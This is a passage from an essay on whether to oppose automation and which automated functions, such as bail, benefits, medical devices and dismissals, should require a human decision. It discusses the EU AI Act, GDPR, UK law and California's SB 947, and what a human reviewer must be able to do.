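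There is also some doubt about what drives the process. *Technique and Control*, a recent study of Ellul, finds that he tended to downplay the role of governments and businesses in innovation. The American and British militaries paid for early computers for particular purposes, such as artillery calculations. If particular organisations push a technology forward, others can bargain with them or regulate them, as Mueller and Merchant want.

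Ellul was more careful on this point than many of his readers. In the American foreword, he described his account as a forecast of what would happen if people failed to "pull themselves together". He named three things that could prove him wrong: a world war, a general awakening to the danger, and an act of God. His account therefore implies that dependence makes refusal harder with each step, but not impossible.

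### Which machines count

A policy against automation needs a definition of automation. If the term covers any function that a person would otherwise carry out, then a plough automates digging and a handloom automates part of weaving. Someone who opposes automation in general but wants to forbid only the power loom and keep the plough needs a different definition.

Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* satirizes the attempt to decide which machines to ban. The people of Erewhon agree to destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years. They reach that figure after years of arguing over whether to spare a mangle that washerwomen liked. They decide against sparing it, and the limit is just long enough to include it.

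Gandhi tried seriously to distinguish the machines he opposed from those he accepted. In 1919 he said that he would penalise the manufacture of labour-saving machines and protect the makers of ploughs that anyone could handle. But a plough saves a great deal of labour, and Gandhi called the handloom a miniature weaving mill. In 1946 he gave a more careful definition, under which a machine was an appliance that displaced human or animal labour instead of supplementing it or making it more efficient. Whether an appliance fits this definition depends on where it is used. A better plough helps a village that is short of workers but puts people out of work where land is scarce. Gandhi seems to have accepted this, since he wrote that an improved plough was a good thing but that millions would starve if one man could use it to till the whole of India.

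Gandhi's exceptions raise the same difficulty. He praised the Singer sewing machine, which he believed its inventor had devised out of love, to spare his wife tedious work. In *Dialogue between G. Ramachandran and Gandhiji on Technology*, his questioner used the argument from connected systems against this exception, objecting that sewing machines come from factories full of ordinary power-driven machinery. Gandhi kept the exception and answered that the state should own or control such factories, which is a demand about the owners' terms. By 1946 he was judging machines one at a time, and he welcomed flush toilets wherever water was plentiful and the poor would not suffer, although they would replace the people forced by caste to carry away excrement.

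Glendinning's list is inconsistent. She would dismantle electromagnetic technologies but keep wind and water power, even though a wind turbine makes electricity by turning a magnet near a coil. She would also dismantle chemical technologies but keep solar power, which depends on the chemical industry to make the panels.

Defenders of a general rule against automation can reply that its cut-off may be somewhat arbitrary, as a speed limit is. Legislators choose a limit without believing that one more mile an hour is wicked. Vagueness alone does not defeat a policy, but people can check a speed limit against its purpose, and a rule against automation needs a purpose too. Glendinning and Winner both suggested that people should be able to understand the technologies that affect them, while Kaczynski's test was whether a small community could maintain them. Both tests are usable, but neither separates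 automated work from work done by hand. A village watermill grinds corn automatically and passes both, while a hospital syringe is worked by hand and fails the second. When general opponents of automation state their objection clearly, they turn out to oppose large or obscure systems.

### Dependence, and lives that machines save

The five steps also apply to many things that hardly anyone wants to refuse. Farming needed fields, stores and tools. It fed a larger population, and after a few generations nobody could return to hunting. Winner saw that this logic applies beyond technology. He wrote that any serious commitment brings further obligations, and that "Anyone who has ever had a child knows this logic full well." Creating dependence is therefore not enough to condemn a machine, since parenthood and plumbing create it too.

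His better point was that people are not free to change systems that they need to survive but neither understand nor control. This narrows the complaint to dependence that people cannot escape, which is a matter of degree and can be remedied without rejecting automation. A hospital can use pumps and still keep its nurses in practice at setting drips by hand, or refuse to buy pumps that work with only one company's records.

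Opposing automation in general does the most harm where a machine keeps someone alive, because a consistent opponent has to accept the deaths the machine would prevent. An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart and, if the rhythm turns deadly, gives a shock within seconds without anyone's approval. No doctor could do the same for a patient asleep at home. In 2002, Arthur Moss and colleagues reported a trial of the device in 1,232 patients whose hearts had been weakened by a heart attack. Over an average of 20 months, 14.2% of those with a defibrillator died, compared with 19.8% of those without.

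Some neo-Luddites accept some modern technology. Roszak admitted in *In Defense of the Living Earth* that he relied on modern medicine and enjoyed films and electricity. He asked whether a neo-Luddite could make so many compromises and answered yes. His position is humane, but someone who decides which machines to accept does not oppose automation in general.

A stronger reply is that defibrillators depend on mines, chip factories and power stations, which also harm people. Glendinning wanted critics to ask "not just what is gained — but what is lost, and by whom", which is a good question about any machine. But answering it requires comparing the gains with the losses, and people who oppose automation in general have decided the result beforehand. Governments can also reduce some of the harms without giving up the technology, for example by making chip factories clean their waste water.

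Winner wanted to avoid the choice. He proposed "epistemological Luddism", in which a group agrees to disconnect a device for a time, observes what it misses and then decides whether to reconnect it. This is a sensible experiment for a television or a car. But Winner thought the best experiment would be to stop repairing technological systems as they broke down, and his examples of systems that society props up included centralised water supply, power and sewers. Although he wrote that he did not advocate any act that would endanger life or safety, it is hard to see how a city could let its sewers fail without endangering anyone. Nordmann, a philosopher, reads Winner more mildly, as someone whose way forward probably involves more and better technologies.

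### How the Amish decide

The Amish, a Christian group of more than 400,000 people in North America, have practised something like Winner's experiment for over a century. They use diesel engines, compressed-air tools, batteries and hospitals, though outsiders often think they oppose technology in general. In *The Riddle of Amish Culture* (1989), the sociologist Donald Kraybill describes how they choose which technologies to use, drawing mostly on the large settlement in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania.

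Each church district, a congregation of roughly 25 to 40 households, has its own *Ordnung*, a largely unwritten code covering dress, conduct and equipment. A new device usually arrives when a member starts using it. If nobody minds, it may become normal. If it causes concern, the ministers discuss it, often with bishops from other districts, and may ask the member to give it up. Members meet twice a year, before communion, to review the *Ordnung*, and each is asked to affirm it. A serious dispute can delay communion until they settle it. In judging a device, they consider its effect on the community much more than whether it works.

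Lancaster's Amish allow some machines for one use and forbid them for another. They may hire a driver but may not own a car, because ownership would let families scatter. They put telephones in shared sheds and kept them out of the house. Many farmers may run machinery from a tractor engine at the barn but must use horses in the field. These rules are evidence against Ellul's view that people had to take a technique whole or leave it.

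The Amish also consider what a technology would connect them to. They objected to the public electricity grid more than to electricity, because a house with a socket can take any appliance. In the late 1960s, dairies began to insist on refrigerated milk tanks, which threatened to bring the grid onto every farm. In negotiations, the Lancaster bishops accepted tanks with diesel-powered cooling and battery-powered stirrers, but refused to have milk collected on Sundays. This is good evidence that refusal doesn't always come too late, at least for people who examine each connection before they accept it.

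The Amish approach has considerable drawbacks. Baptised members who defy the *Ordnung* face excommunication and shunning, which can cut them off from their families. Children generally leave school at about 14, so leaving the church means starting again with little education. Women can vote, but only men can be ministers, and ministers lead the discussion of household appliances that mostly women would use. Disputes over technology have helped to split congregations, and the telephone played a part in one such split in Lancaster around 1910. Some stricter groups refused the milk tanks and had to sell their milk for cheesemaking at a lower price. The Amish also rely on neighbours who have not refused the technology, including those who own the cars they hire and train the surgeons who treat them.

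A government could not copy this, because it cannot shun people for buying a tractor, and it probably should not want to. It could copy the habit of asking about connections before a machine is adopted, and of permitting the machine only for some functions.

### Presuming that automation is good

Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, took the opposite general position in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wrote that more technology can solve any material problem. He listed the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back when something new might do serious harm, among his enemies. He also wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths a delayed AI could have prevented are a form of murder.

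Andreessen is right that delay kills people when the machine works, as the defibrillator trial shows, and general opponents of automation tend to overlook this. But his argument is as broad as theirs and has the same problems. His "technology" includes rota software, drug pumps and weapons, without distinguishing between them. If delay were murder, every safety trial would be murder too, including the one that established what defibrillators do. Faulty machines also harm people. Between 2005 and 2009 the US Food and Drug Administration received about 56,000 reports of harm or malfunction involving infusion pumps, including some deaths, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. Not every report meant that the pump was at fault, but the agency did find software errors and poor design.

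Technology's overall record is little help in judging the next pump, whether one cites the benefits or a long list of industrial disasters. Winner quotes a claim from a report for the US National Academy of Sciences that the benefits of technology "vastly outweigh all the injuries". That may well be true, but it describes the total rather than any particular device. Mueller made a related point about work when he told Computer Weekly's *AI interview* that it is a "dramatic oversimplification" to say that AI will inevitably free people from drudgery, because the result depends on how employers use it.

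The two extremes also share the premise that technology can't be restricted. Winner quotes an enthusiast for rapid change who wrote that "A restricted technology is a contradiction in terms". Ellul held the same premise, which he put as "all or nothing", but drew the opposite conclusion from it. Amish farmers who use a tractor at the barn but horses in the field are evidence against both views.

American regulators already restrict some machines but not others. A company must get clearance from the Food and Drug Administration before it sells an infusion pump, so the burden of proof falls on the seller. Staff-scheduling software also has some high-stakes functions, but it generally needs no clearance because Congress exempted administrative software in 2016.

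## Choosing which functions need a person

Regulatory clearance lets hospitals buy an infusion pump but does not determine which of its functions a nurse must control. That choice depends on six considerations: how much harm an error would do, whether anyone could undo it, whether a person would notice it in time, how often unfamiliar cases arise, whether someone must answer for the result, and whether the people affected have a claim to be judged by a person. Only the last two would still matter if machines made no mistakes.

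### Reasons that depend on error

Two functions of the same product can differ greatly in how severe a failure would be. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of home heating. Software that controls combustion in a gas appliance could cause carbon monoxide poisoning or an explosion if it failed. Software that schedules the heating around a family's habits could only leave them cold or with a higher bill. Only the combustion software meets the test of severity. But severity alone does not call for a person, since a boiler needs a gas valve that closes by itself rather than an attendant.

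A person should examine a deportation case before the agency acts if the deportee faces torture, because reopening the file later cannot undo the harm. A library can refund a wrong fine, so irreversibility is not a reason to require human review there. Many errors are only partly reversible. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whom an automated background check wrongly disqualified from federal housing assistance. The mistake came to light only when a conscientious person looked into the result. An agency can restore a housing benefit, but a family may lose its home while waiting.

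A person is useful only if they can notice an error while there is still time to act. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI should brake before a collision but fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver notices and brakes just in time, so a person is useful here, though the margin is narrow. Anti-lock brakes change the pressure several times a second, too fast for a driver to notice one wrong pulse, so safety has to come from testing and from brakes that still work if the electronics fail.

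People have also had an advantage in cases unlike any in the machine's records. Early in 2020, the hospital records available for training triage software contained nothing about covid-19, while doctors could at least reason from other infections. By contrast, the search for defective water pipes in Flint, Michigan, covered many similar houses, and the city had a machine-learning tool that was very good at predicting which ones had them. Huq reports that the city dropped the tool in 2018 under pressure from residents, and that people then found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Human control made this function worse, and the stakes were high because lead in drinking water does severe and lasting harm.

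A rule based on these four reasons should be able to lapse as machines improve. Under an equivalence test, a person stays involved until someone shows that the function would be at least as safe without them.

### Reasons that would survive a perfect machine

Even if a machine always reached the right result, someone who lost unemployment benefits might still want an official to explain the decision and take responsibility for it. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for AI to recommend rulings on disputed benefit claims, based on hearing transcripts and documents. A human referee would review and sign each ruling, and the state hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. The claimant could hold the referee accountable, but a referee who spends five minutes on a file may not be able to explain much of the decision.

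Calculating interest on a savings account does not need a person under the test of answerability. The bank owes the customer the right sum and can answer for it without assigning an employee to each calculation. The official who approved a piece of software and set its rules can often answer for all its results together. A person has to answer for each case separately only when the rules leave room for discretion, because then somebody must explain why the decision went against a particular claimant.

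The argument for having a person decide is strongest in criminal sentencing and weak in medical diagnosis. The legal scholar Tim Wu argued in an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books that a patient has little reason to prefer a human doctor if an AI gives more accurate readings. He thought the same of self-driving cars that have fewer accidents than human drivers. People largely agree on what counts as success in medicine and driving, but they often disagree about it in law.

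Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made the best-known argument for keeping computers out of such functions. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' remarks into questions, and he was alarmed that some psychiatrists wanted to automate therapy. *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Just Tech's summary of his 1976 book of that name, sets out his distinction between deciding and choosing. He held that a programmer can hand deciding to a computer because it is calculation, but that choosing takes judgement, which draws on emotions and other things nobody can calculate.

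Weizenbaum granted that a computer might sometimes rule correctly in a court case. But he objected that it would do so on grounds no human being should accept, because its intelligence would be alien to human concerns. He therefore opposed using computers in place of "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". A review of his book, which akito-fujita (2023) reproduces on a blog, criticizes him for finding no benefit large enough to justify such uses. It adds that competent doctors and managers will learn the limits of their tools before using them, but Weizenbaum objected even to careful use.

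He also argued, more modestly, that because nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". This argument would no longer hold if someone built a wise computer, though his objection to correct rulings on alien grounds would still hold. He never quite explained how such a ruling wrongs the defendant.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue from equality among citizens that in a democracy, whoever judges others should be open to judgement in turn. A juror who convicts a neighbour knows that she could one day be the defendant and he the juror, so judgement becomes part of how citizens rule themselves. A computer cannot go to prison, however accurate it is. They suggest that courts will be ready for robot judges when they have robot defendants. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez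 (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that being able to imagine oneself as the defendant encourages mercy, which they think nobody could automate even in principle.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument applies to judging people, so it gives no reason to put a person in charge of a pump or a boiler. It also fits juries better than judges, since a salaried judge who hears eviction cases is unlikely to be evicted. Role reversal may be valuable mainly because it makes judges careful and humble. If officials could get the same care from a machine through measures such as testing and appeals, it would matter less that the machine can't go to prison. They can answer that equality between judge and judged matters for its own sake, but this will mostly persuade people who already feel that it does.

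### Whether anyone has a right to a human decision

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that any such reason gives people a general right to a human decision. He first argues that every machine decision already has a human element, because people choose the data, the goal and the settings of every machine-learning tool. For the right to mean anything, it must be a right to have a person look at the case after the machine has classified it.

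Huq then tests the possible grounds for such a right. He rejects accuracy because he thinks machines often make fewer errors than people at tasks both can perform. He is also not sure that people treat each other with more dignity than machines do. A benefit claimant may find it worse to have a hurried stranger go through her failings than to get a result from software that cannot dislike her. He rejects mercy because judges grant it at their discretion and nobody is entitled to it.

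Catherine Taylor's case is harder for Huq, since it took a person to find the error. He accepts that people know things about themselves that a database lacks. But he argues that adding human review to every machine decision has drawbacks, and could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off overall. He would rather give them a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which means at least that the tool does not rely on flawed data and meets the industry's usual standards.

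This argument works better against an individual right to a human decision than against a policy of requiring one. Huq grants that requiring a person can usefully slow a government down, for instance in its use of lethal drones, and he calls human decisions a useful but not essential tool for designing institutions. A legislature can therefore want human decisions without believing that anyone has a right to them.

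Huq also exempts moral questions, including much of what courts decide at trial, at least until someone can "settle morals by machine". He would therefore keep juries for now, as would Brennan-Marquez and Henderson. They disagree about predictive decisions such as bail, and about what should happen if machines became good at moral reasoning. Huq would then lose his reason for keeping machines out of the jury room, but Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would still have theirs. Huq was writing in 2020 about tools that make predictions from past records. The Nevada software already goes further, because it also supplies its own analysis of each claim.

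Huq suspects that the wish for a human decision is partly a matter of taste that the next generation may not share. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public may eventually call for governments to use AI to make decisions.

### How European law draws the line

According to *The right to human decision*, the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States have all endorsed some version of a right to a human decision. The EU's version, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018 and covers fully automated decisions that have legal effects on a person or "similarly significantly" affect them. Stopping a welfare payment has a legal effect, and refusing an online loan application counts as similarly significant. Under official guidance cited in the paper, targeted advertising usually falls below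 the threshold, unless it is especially intrusive or the advertiser knows of a person's vulnerabilities.

This threshold depends on the effect of the decision, so an excellent credit-scoring program falls under the same rule as a poor one, and the protection does not lapse as machines improve. The rule has wide exceptions, however, and a company may automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on contract or consent, it must still let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result. The rule also covers only decisions made "solely" by machine, which tempts companies to add a token reviewer. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the rule this way by ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

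EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the Commission had proposed to weaken Article 22 by no longer treating it as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among the member states left the proposal out. The wider package of changes to data and privacy law was still before legislators in July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

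The EU's AI Act instead lists high-risk functions and places duties on the companies that make or use AI for them, including a duty to design systems that people can oversee. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. Only the uses named under each area count. As the law firm Osborne Clarke explains, software that ranks patients in an emergency department is high-risk, but tools for managing appointments or transcribing emergency calls are not. Rota software, which American law largely exempts, could count under employment if it assigns work based on nurses' personal traits.

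Some of the distinctions are narrow. In one example from the European Commission, a health authority uses software to invite people for screening such as mammograms. The software is high-risk if it also evaluates whether they are eligible, but it generally falls outside the entry on public services if it only identifies people who need preventive care.

Putting a person in charge does not take a system off the list. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for. This is sensible, since companies would otherwise have an incentive to add an approval button just to escape the rules. A company can claim an exemption on other grounds, for instance if its system does only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for someone else's assessment, but not if the system profiles people.

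### The 2026 changes

A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a toy, that must pass an outside assessment before sale. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the duties for both groups. Duties for the listed uses will now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026, and duties for products will start on 2 August 2028 instead of in August 2027.

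The same regulation narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component still qualifies if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. But software that serves only comfort, efficiency or convenience no longer qualifies unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An AI brake on a forklift qualifies because of its purpose. Lane assistance qualifies even if the carmaker sells it as a convenience, because a failure could steer the car into a collision. Software that recommends music in a toy meets neither condition.

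The test of what happens when a system fails now matters a great deal, because makers write their own statements of purpose and can describe a safety feature as an efficiency tool. They have less control over what a failure would do. One group of systems seems to lose coverage, because the general definition covers danger to property, while the clause that brings efficiency software back in covers only health and safety. For example, software that optimises an unstaffed cold store and could ruin the stock might have qualified before but probably does not now. That loss is reasonable if the rules are meant to protect people.

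The treatment of machinery drew more criticism. AI safety components in forklifts and industrial robots can still count as high-risk, but most of the AI Act's duties no longer apply to them directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the separate Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Ståhl and Romani, writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, call this a two-year limbo and fear that the new rules will be weaker. The delay matters less than they suggest, because the duties for lifts and other products do not start until the same day. Their fear of weaker rules is better founded, because the Commission has yet to write the requirements that will replace the ones workers could already read.

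### Bail

After an arrest, an American judge usually has to decide whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Many courts give the judge a score that estimates the risk of a new crime or a missed court date, based on the defendant's age, record and similar facts. A state could go further and let the scoring software decide.

A court can do severe harm by wrongly jailing or releasing a defendant. A wrongly jailed defendant can lose her job or home, and a wrongly released one can kill somebody. These errors are also only partly reversible, because freeing a prisoner doesn't give back the time she has already spent in jail.

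A court usually finds out when a defendant it released commits a crime, but it almost never learns that someone it jailed would have behaved well, because she had no chance to show it. Judges get no better feedback on the second kind of mistake than software does. At a hearing, however, a judge can catch a factual error, such as a conviction that belongs to someone with the same name.

Most bail cases are routine, and Huq includes bail among the decisions for which governments have enough past cases to make predictions. In a few cases, though, something unusual matters more than the defendant's history. A violent record is a poor guide to the danger posed by a defendant who was paralysed last week, and a judge would see that at once.

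These four criteria support requiring a human judge, but that case could weaken. Huq cites an estimate that software could cut repeat offending among released domestic violence defendants from 20% to 10%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on AI in bail, sentencing and parole and found it so fragmented that it is difficult to tell what is known.

The other two criteria do not depend on that research. A defendant awaiting trial is legally innocent, and if the state jails her, she can fairly ask who decided and why the risk was high enough. A risk score cannot settle the second question, because if one in ten defendants with her score will commit a violent crime, somebody still has to decide whether that justifies jailing the other nine. Even with perfect forecasts, it would still be an open question whether a state may jail people for things they have not yet done.

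These reasons apply only to jailing people, because hardly anyone insists on a human judge before being released. A state could let software release defendants whose risk is below a limit that legislators have set, and require a judge to hear the case before anyone goes to jail. If a released defendant hurts somebody, the victim may well want someone to answer for it, and the legislators who chose the limit can answer for it.

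Existing law is compatible with this division. In a 2016 sentencing case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that a risk score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Huq thinks the ruling also rules out fully automated bail decisions. In Europe, a separate directive restricts fully automated decisions in criminal prosecutions, which the GDPR does not cover. The AI Act's list includes software that assesses a person's risk of offending.

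### Whether "high-stakes" can mean anything

A critic of this approach could object that "high-stakes" can mean whatever the person using it wants. Almost any function can hurt somebody, and even a late bus can make a passenger lose her job. According to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, the Commission's draft classifies smartwatch AI as high-risk if it detects feelings from data such as heart rate. "High-stakes" could also end up covering nothing if every company describes its system as a convenience.

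The usual reply is that all risk regulation draws such lines. Regulators let shops sell some medicines freely and require a prescription for others, and nobody concludes that "dangerous drug" is meaningless. This shows that a government may draw a line somewhere, but not that it has chosen a good place for it.

The six criteria limit how far the list of functions can be stretched. Anyone who wants to add a function has to name an error and explain how a person would catch it, or name someone who deserves an answer. Bus timetables would not qualify, because a dispatcher who approved every change would rarely know which passenger was about to lose her job because of it. The smartwatch is a closer case, because a wrong guess about its owner's mood does little harm if only she sees it but could lose her a promotion if it reached her employer.

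In practice, the bigger danger is that too few functions will be classified as needing a person, because the company that classifies a system is often the one that sells it. Under the AI Act, companies assess for themselves whether a listed system qualifies for an exemption. The European Commission would at least treat programs that jointly shape a decision as one system, which would stop companies from splitting a hiring tool into several harmless-looking programs. Companies have less freedom with products, because they cannot choose whether a product belongs to a class that needs stricter scrutiny. The Act's list is exhaustive, so it cannot stretch to cover everything, but a dangerous use that nobody foresaw stays off it until the Commission adds it.

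## Specifying what the person must be able to do

A legislature that decides to keep a person in a function must also specify what that person has to be able to do. Otherwise an employer can comply by just adding a signature. Dismissal is a good test because losing a livelihood is a grave harm and California passed a law about automated dismissals in September 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), mentions a company that put AI cameras in its delivery vans to judge how safely people drove. The cameras marked drivers down when other cars cut them off, and some drivers lost bonuses as a result. Suppose a company also dismissed the drivers with the lowest scores, with a manager approving each dismissal. Whether she controls the outcome or merely signs for it depends on several things that a law can require.

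### Tracking and tracing

The first kind of control is usually called meaningful human control. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, credit the phrase to Article 36, a British campaign group. From 2013 the group argued that international law should require such control over individual attacks by autonomous weapons. It held that no machine should apply force without any human control, and that some human control is too limited to count as meaningful. In 2016 Heather Roff and Richard Moyes gave an example of such inadequate control, in which a person presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates that they should, "without cognitive clarity or awareness".

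Many governments accepted the phrase more readily than a ban on such weapons, partly because it did not require them to define "autonomy". The phrase was also vague, and Abbink and colleagues still call its precise meaning an open question.

The most developed answer comes from two philosophers, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, in a paper of 2018. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for systems made up of people and machines:

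- **Tracking.** The system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, however much software stands between the people and the result.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand what it can do, and to understand that others may fairly hold that person responsible for its effects.

If one of the van drivers brakes hard because a child has run into the road, any sensible manager would count this in her favour, but the camera lowers her score just as if she had been texting. If she loses her job over it, the company fails the tracking condition, because a reason that people would treat as decisive made no difference. The company could fix this with better software or, since the condition applies to the whole arrangement and not only to the camera, by having somebody watch the footage and correct the score.

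Tracing can fail even if the scores are right. The manager who signs may never have learned what lowers a score. The engineers who built the camera know, but they think of it as a coaching tool and don't expect to answer for dismissals. The executive who linked scores to dismissals expects to answer for the policy but doesn't know how the camera works. All of them contributed to the dismissal, but none meets both parts of the condition.

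Neither condition requires anyone to approve individual decisions. An implanted defibrillator delivers a shock without anyone's approval, but it does what the cardiologist who programmed it would want, and the cardiologist understands the device and can answer for it, so it meets both conditions. The van company could fail both even if someone signed every dismissal. These conditions are a real improvement on asking whether a person is in the loop, but they are less useful to a legislator who needs to know what information the manager should have.

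The theory also leaves open whose reasons the system should track. The company wants cheap deliveries, the driver wants a fair hearing, and people on the route want slower vans. In 2020, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio tried to sort these reasons by how directly they bear on a machine's behaviour, from a driver's immediate plan to society's general wish for safe roads. But sorting them doesn't settle which should prevail when they conflict, which is usually what the parties are arguing about.

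Tracing may be too easy to satisfy. It requires someone who is in a position to understand the system and the blame that may follow from its use, so a company could send a junior manager on a training course and name her as the responsible person. She would then formally meet the condition without having had any influence over how the company used the scores.

Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher who writes on military ethics, made a broader criticism in 2023, arguing that people want meaningful human control for at least five purposes, including safety, accountability and dignity, and that these call for different kinds of control at different times. Testing the van company's cameras on thousands of journeys will probably improve the accuracy of its scores more than a manager's review would, but it does nothing to make someone answerable to the driver. Her criticism is persuasive, and it means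 that a law requiring "meaningful" control without naming a purpose leaves the employer to choose one.

### Five requirements for a reviewer

Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) came closer to something a legislator could use, arguing that an overseer needs enough power to change what happens, suitable access to information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The last two are hard to write into law, but a legislature can require conditions that make them more likely. For a reviewer of individual decisions, this means five requirements.

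The reviewer needs information that does not come from the machine's output. A manager who sees only a score of 41 out of 100 can do little except agree with it. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators relied on a control panel light that went out when the system ordered a valve to close. They thought the valve had closed, but it had stuck open and the reactor was losing coolant. In the van company, independent information could include the driver's own account or a report from another road user.

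The reviewer also needs time. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had used software to refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna defended the process as a way to speed up payment for routine procedures. A law can hardly set the number of minutes for each case, because cases differ, but it could limit how many cases an employer gives each reviewer.

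The person needs to understand both the machine and the work it assesses. The manager should know that the camera misclassifies careful braking as careless, and know enough about driving to recognise careful braking herself. A former driver with a day's training on the software might do this better than a data analyst.

Authority to refuse means her refusal stops the dismissal. If she can only send a comment to the executive who wants the driver dismissed, she is an adviser. Finally, she must be able to refuse without penalty. If a company grants managers full authority in its handbook but ranks them by how often they overrule the software, most of them will understand that it wants them to follow the software.

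The five requirements make control possible, but a reviewer who meets them all could still make the decision worse. In experiments on automation bias, people often follow a machine even when they have evidence that it is wrong.

### European and British rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, comes closest to describing the overseer. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of her own tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Software for deciding dismissals is on the Act's high-risk list, so from December 2027 the camera's maker would have to provide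 a way to overrule the score, and the van company would have to appoint someone fit to do it.

Neither article requires evidence from outside the system or protects overseers whose employers dislike their decisions. Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, and requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Legislators may waive this requirement for police and border authorities. Two reviewers can still make the same mistake if they are looking at the same poor photograph.

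Data protection law's safeguards apply only to decisions that a machine makes alone, so courts have to determine how much human involvement exempts a decision from them. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, added by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Profiling means using software to evaluate a person's behaviour or characteristics, as the van cameras do.

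The new British rules allow most solely automated decisions, as long as the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them contest it and obtain human intervention. Whether the driver gets these safeguards therefore depends on whether human involvement in the decision counts as "meaningful". The Act does not list what makes involvement meaningful, though it lets a minister define it by regulation. Older guidance from the EU's data protection authorities requires someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

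A Dutch court has applied this kind of test to dismissals. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers whom its software had flagged for suspected fraud, and it argued that employees had reviewed the cases. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown that this review was much more than symbolic. The court put the burden of proof on Uber, which is sensible because a dismissed driver cannot see how the company reviewed the case.

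The EU court's SCHUFA ruling of the same year concerned a loan decision split between two companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored people on how likely they were to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it disclosed only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision. The bank, however, did not know how the score worked. The court ruled that the score itself counts as the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, because otherwise neither company would have had to explain the result.

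The same reasoning could apply to a camera maker whose scores determine who loses a job. Whether someone "draws strongly" on a score is a question of fact, and in SCHUFA's case the German court had found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. A high rate of agreement with a score is good evidence that people rely on it, but it is poor evidence of error, because a careful reviewer would also agree with an accurate score most of the time. The ruling is consistent with the EDPS's advice on systems that people rely on heavily.

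### What California requires before a dismissal

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. The legislation tracker GovBuddy reproduces the signed text in *SB 947* (2026). The law covers "automated decision systems", and the van cameras clearly qualify. The term includes any computation from machine learning, statistics or data analysis that produces a score, classification or recommendation, helps or replaces human judgement, and materially affects people.

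An employer's duties depend on how much it relies on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. Relying solely on the system is illegal. An employer that relies on it "primarily" must direct a human to corroborate the decision, and one that relies on it less need not review anything. Nobody defined "primarily", so the van company could have its manager glance at a personnel file and then argue that the score was one factor among several.

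The reviewer may corroborate the decision with the data behind the machine's output "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information". The law gives managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews as examples of such information, but requires none of them. How much this matters depends on which data the reviewer checks. Checking either the camera's log or the video appears to comply, but the log would lead the manager to corroborate a mistake, because it shows eleven incidents of harsh braking, exactly as the score implies. The video, which the system also collected, would show her the other car cutting in.

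The next clause is stronger. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to discipline or dismiss anyone. The reviewer's conclusion therefore binds the employer. But the law does not require her to be competent or to have enough time, and it does not expressly protect her from punishment for reaching a conclusion the employer dislikes. Its ban on retaliation covers employees who assert their rights or help to enforce the law, and a reviewer who rejected an output might argue that she was helping to enforce it.

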